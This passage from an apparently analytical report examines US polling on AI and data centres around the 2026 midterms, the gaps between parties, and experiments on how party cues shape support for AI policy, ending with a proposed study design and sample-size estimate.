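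This gives campaigns a reason to consider who would enforce their proposals. If the president's appointees enforce a law, one party's voters have to trust people they dislike, and the roles may reverse in 2029. Enforcement through independent auditors or private lawsuits would depend less on who wins elections. It might also reassure legislators, who have worried about the other party's appointees enforcing the Kids Online Safety Act.

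### Is AI a major factor or the 19th issue?

Polls cited after the November elections gave conflicting pictures of how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters said data centres were "crucial" (23%) or a "major" factor (33%) in their vote for Congress, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The Cato Institute describes the question as covering AI as well as data centres, and gives similar totals for Ohio, Texas and Mississippi. But the conservative outlet Blaze Media (2026) reported that AI and data centres ranked "a distant 19th" in a New York Times/Siena survey, citing Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group.

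The pollsters had asked for different kinds of answer. NBC's voters rated how much the subject mattered to them, and could call several subjects crucial. The Times and Siena wanted to know the one issue that mattered most. Pew and Gallup also polled voters on their priorities that autumn:

| Poll | What voters said about AI or data centres | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll, November | How large a factor they were in the vote | 56% crucial or major |
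| Pew, published in October | How important AI was to the vote, as one of 16 issues | 44% "very important", 11th of 16 |
| Gallup, autumn | Where they stood among 11 issues | 10th of 11 |
| Times/Siena, September | Whether they were the single most important issue | Under 1% |

A voter who chose the economy in the Times/Siena survey could also have truthfully told NBC that data centres were a major factor. The two polls' results are also closer than the headline figures suggest. According to the Cato Institute, AI came last among the issues in several NBC exit polls, behind subjects such as the cost of living and corruption, so 56% was a low score in a format where most issues score highly.

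The 19th-place ranking is also imprecise. Only 11 of the survey's 1,503 voters named AI or data centres, which puts the true share at roughly 0.3% to 1.2%. When many minor issues attract a handful of people each, a few answers could move one of them several places. The Cato Institute cites an October Times/Siena survey that also found under 1%, so the ranking may come from either month.

Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives the best comparison between the parties, because it asked everyone about the same list of issues. It found that 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters considered AI "very important" to their vote. That 20-point gap is much smaller than the 51-point gap on climate and the environment, which 66% of Democratic voters and 15% of Republican voters considered very important.

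Because so few voters rank AI as their top issue, members of Congress can safely ignore their own supporters' views on it, as Republicans did on net neutrality. Data centres may be an exception in some places. Between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. It grew at least as much among Republicans as among Democrats, even though Trump supports building data centres.

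Republicans are less hostile to data centres built somewhere else. TechRadar's *Surprise surprise, AI data centers are still incredibly unpopular across the US* (2026) reports that Trump's 2024 voters split 49% in favour to 47% against when the Times and Siena asked about construction "in the U.S." rather than in the respondent's area. Pew found that 44% of Republican voters disliked politicians who support local data centres, 14% liked them and 42% did not mind either way. Among opponents in the Times/Siena survey, Democrats mentioned the environment almost twice as often as Republicans, who were more likely to say they distrusted AI in general. These figures help a campaign for local moratoria more than one for a national ban.

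It is harder to say whether data centres changed anyone's vote. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults in August in which people who opposed local data centres favoured the Democratic House candidate over the Republican by 48% to 25%. Much of that lead reflects greater opposition to data centres among Democrats. Some link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, but people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have picked up their opposition from Democratic candidates. A single survey cannot show which came first, so researchers would have to ask the same people about both subjects several times during a campaign.

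### Experiments with party cues on AI

In Geoffrey Cohen's experiment on welfare, students followed their party whatever the plan said. If people respond to AI policy the same way, the broad support in these polls could disappear once party leaders take opposite sides. Researchers could test this by randomly attaching a party or politician to an AI policy, but few experiments come close, and none of the 2025 and 2026 experiments described here fully does so.

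The closest experiment linked a chatbot to a political party. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) studied 2,144 Americans who discussed economic policy with a chatbot in December 2025 and early January 2026. Some first read a warning that the chatbot's training data might be skewed against their side, illustrated with a photograph of OpenAI's Sam Altman beside either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The warning made the chatbot 28% less persuasive. People evidently discount a source that they think belongs to the other party, but the experiment did not test whether they also discount a law they associate with that party.

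The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, compared voters' agreement with statements about AI by Pope Leo XIV, Senator Josh Hawley and the investor Marc Andreessen. Voters agreed more with the pope and Hawley than with Andreessen. Each statement was different, so the comparison could not isolate the effect of who was speaking. People may have liked Hawley's view of AI companies regardless of their opinion of him.

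In December 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress (2025) polled voters on a bill to stop states from regulating AI. With no sponsor named, 57% of Democrats sided against it. The pollsters then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans in Congress were behind the bill, and 71% said Democratic leaders should oppose it. The 14-point difference is not a reliable measure of how much this information changed their views, because the second question was about what party leaders should do and the same people answered both. A proper test would have asked two randomly chosen groups the same question and named Trump to only one.

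Two other studies leave out party cues that they could have included. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment run in seven countries, including the United States, in December 2025. Participants chose between packages whose features varied at random, which shows how much each feature matters. They generally preferred public oversight to self-regulation by companies, and safety to innovation. Party endorsement was not one of the features. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an online experiment scheduled for August to November 2026, asks people to think about AI from the standpoint of different identities, such as their economic one, and then to divide $100 among four organisations. It does not vary who backs a policy.

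Trade policy is a better model. Ma and Miles (2025) invented a free trade agreement and randomly varied which parties supported it. Support fell significantly among people who learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party backed it. This suggests that AI campaigns should test hostile cues as well as friendly ones, since one party's early enthusiasm for a bill might reduce support for it in the other.

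An AI version of Cohen's experiment could use a real bill, the FRONTIER Act. It has sponsors from both parties, so researchers could truthfully tell one group about the Republican sponsors, another about the Democrats, a third about both and a fourth about neither. They could then vary the bill's contents, as Cohen did, to see whether people still notice the difference between strict and weak rules. A second survey a few weeks later would show whether the effect lasted.

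The study would need about 3,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point change in support. That assumes 60% of a party's voters support a bill with no sponsor named, which means about 380 voters in each of four groups per party, across two parties. Detecting a five-point change, which could still matter in a close Senate race, would take about 12,000 people, roughly twelve times as many as the AI Policy Institute surveyed.
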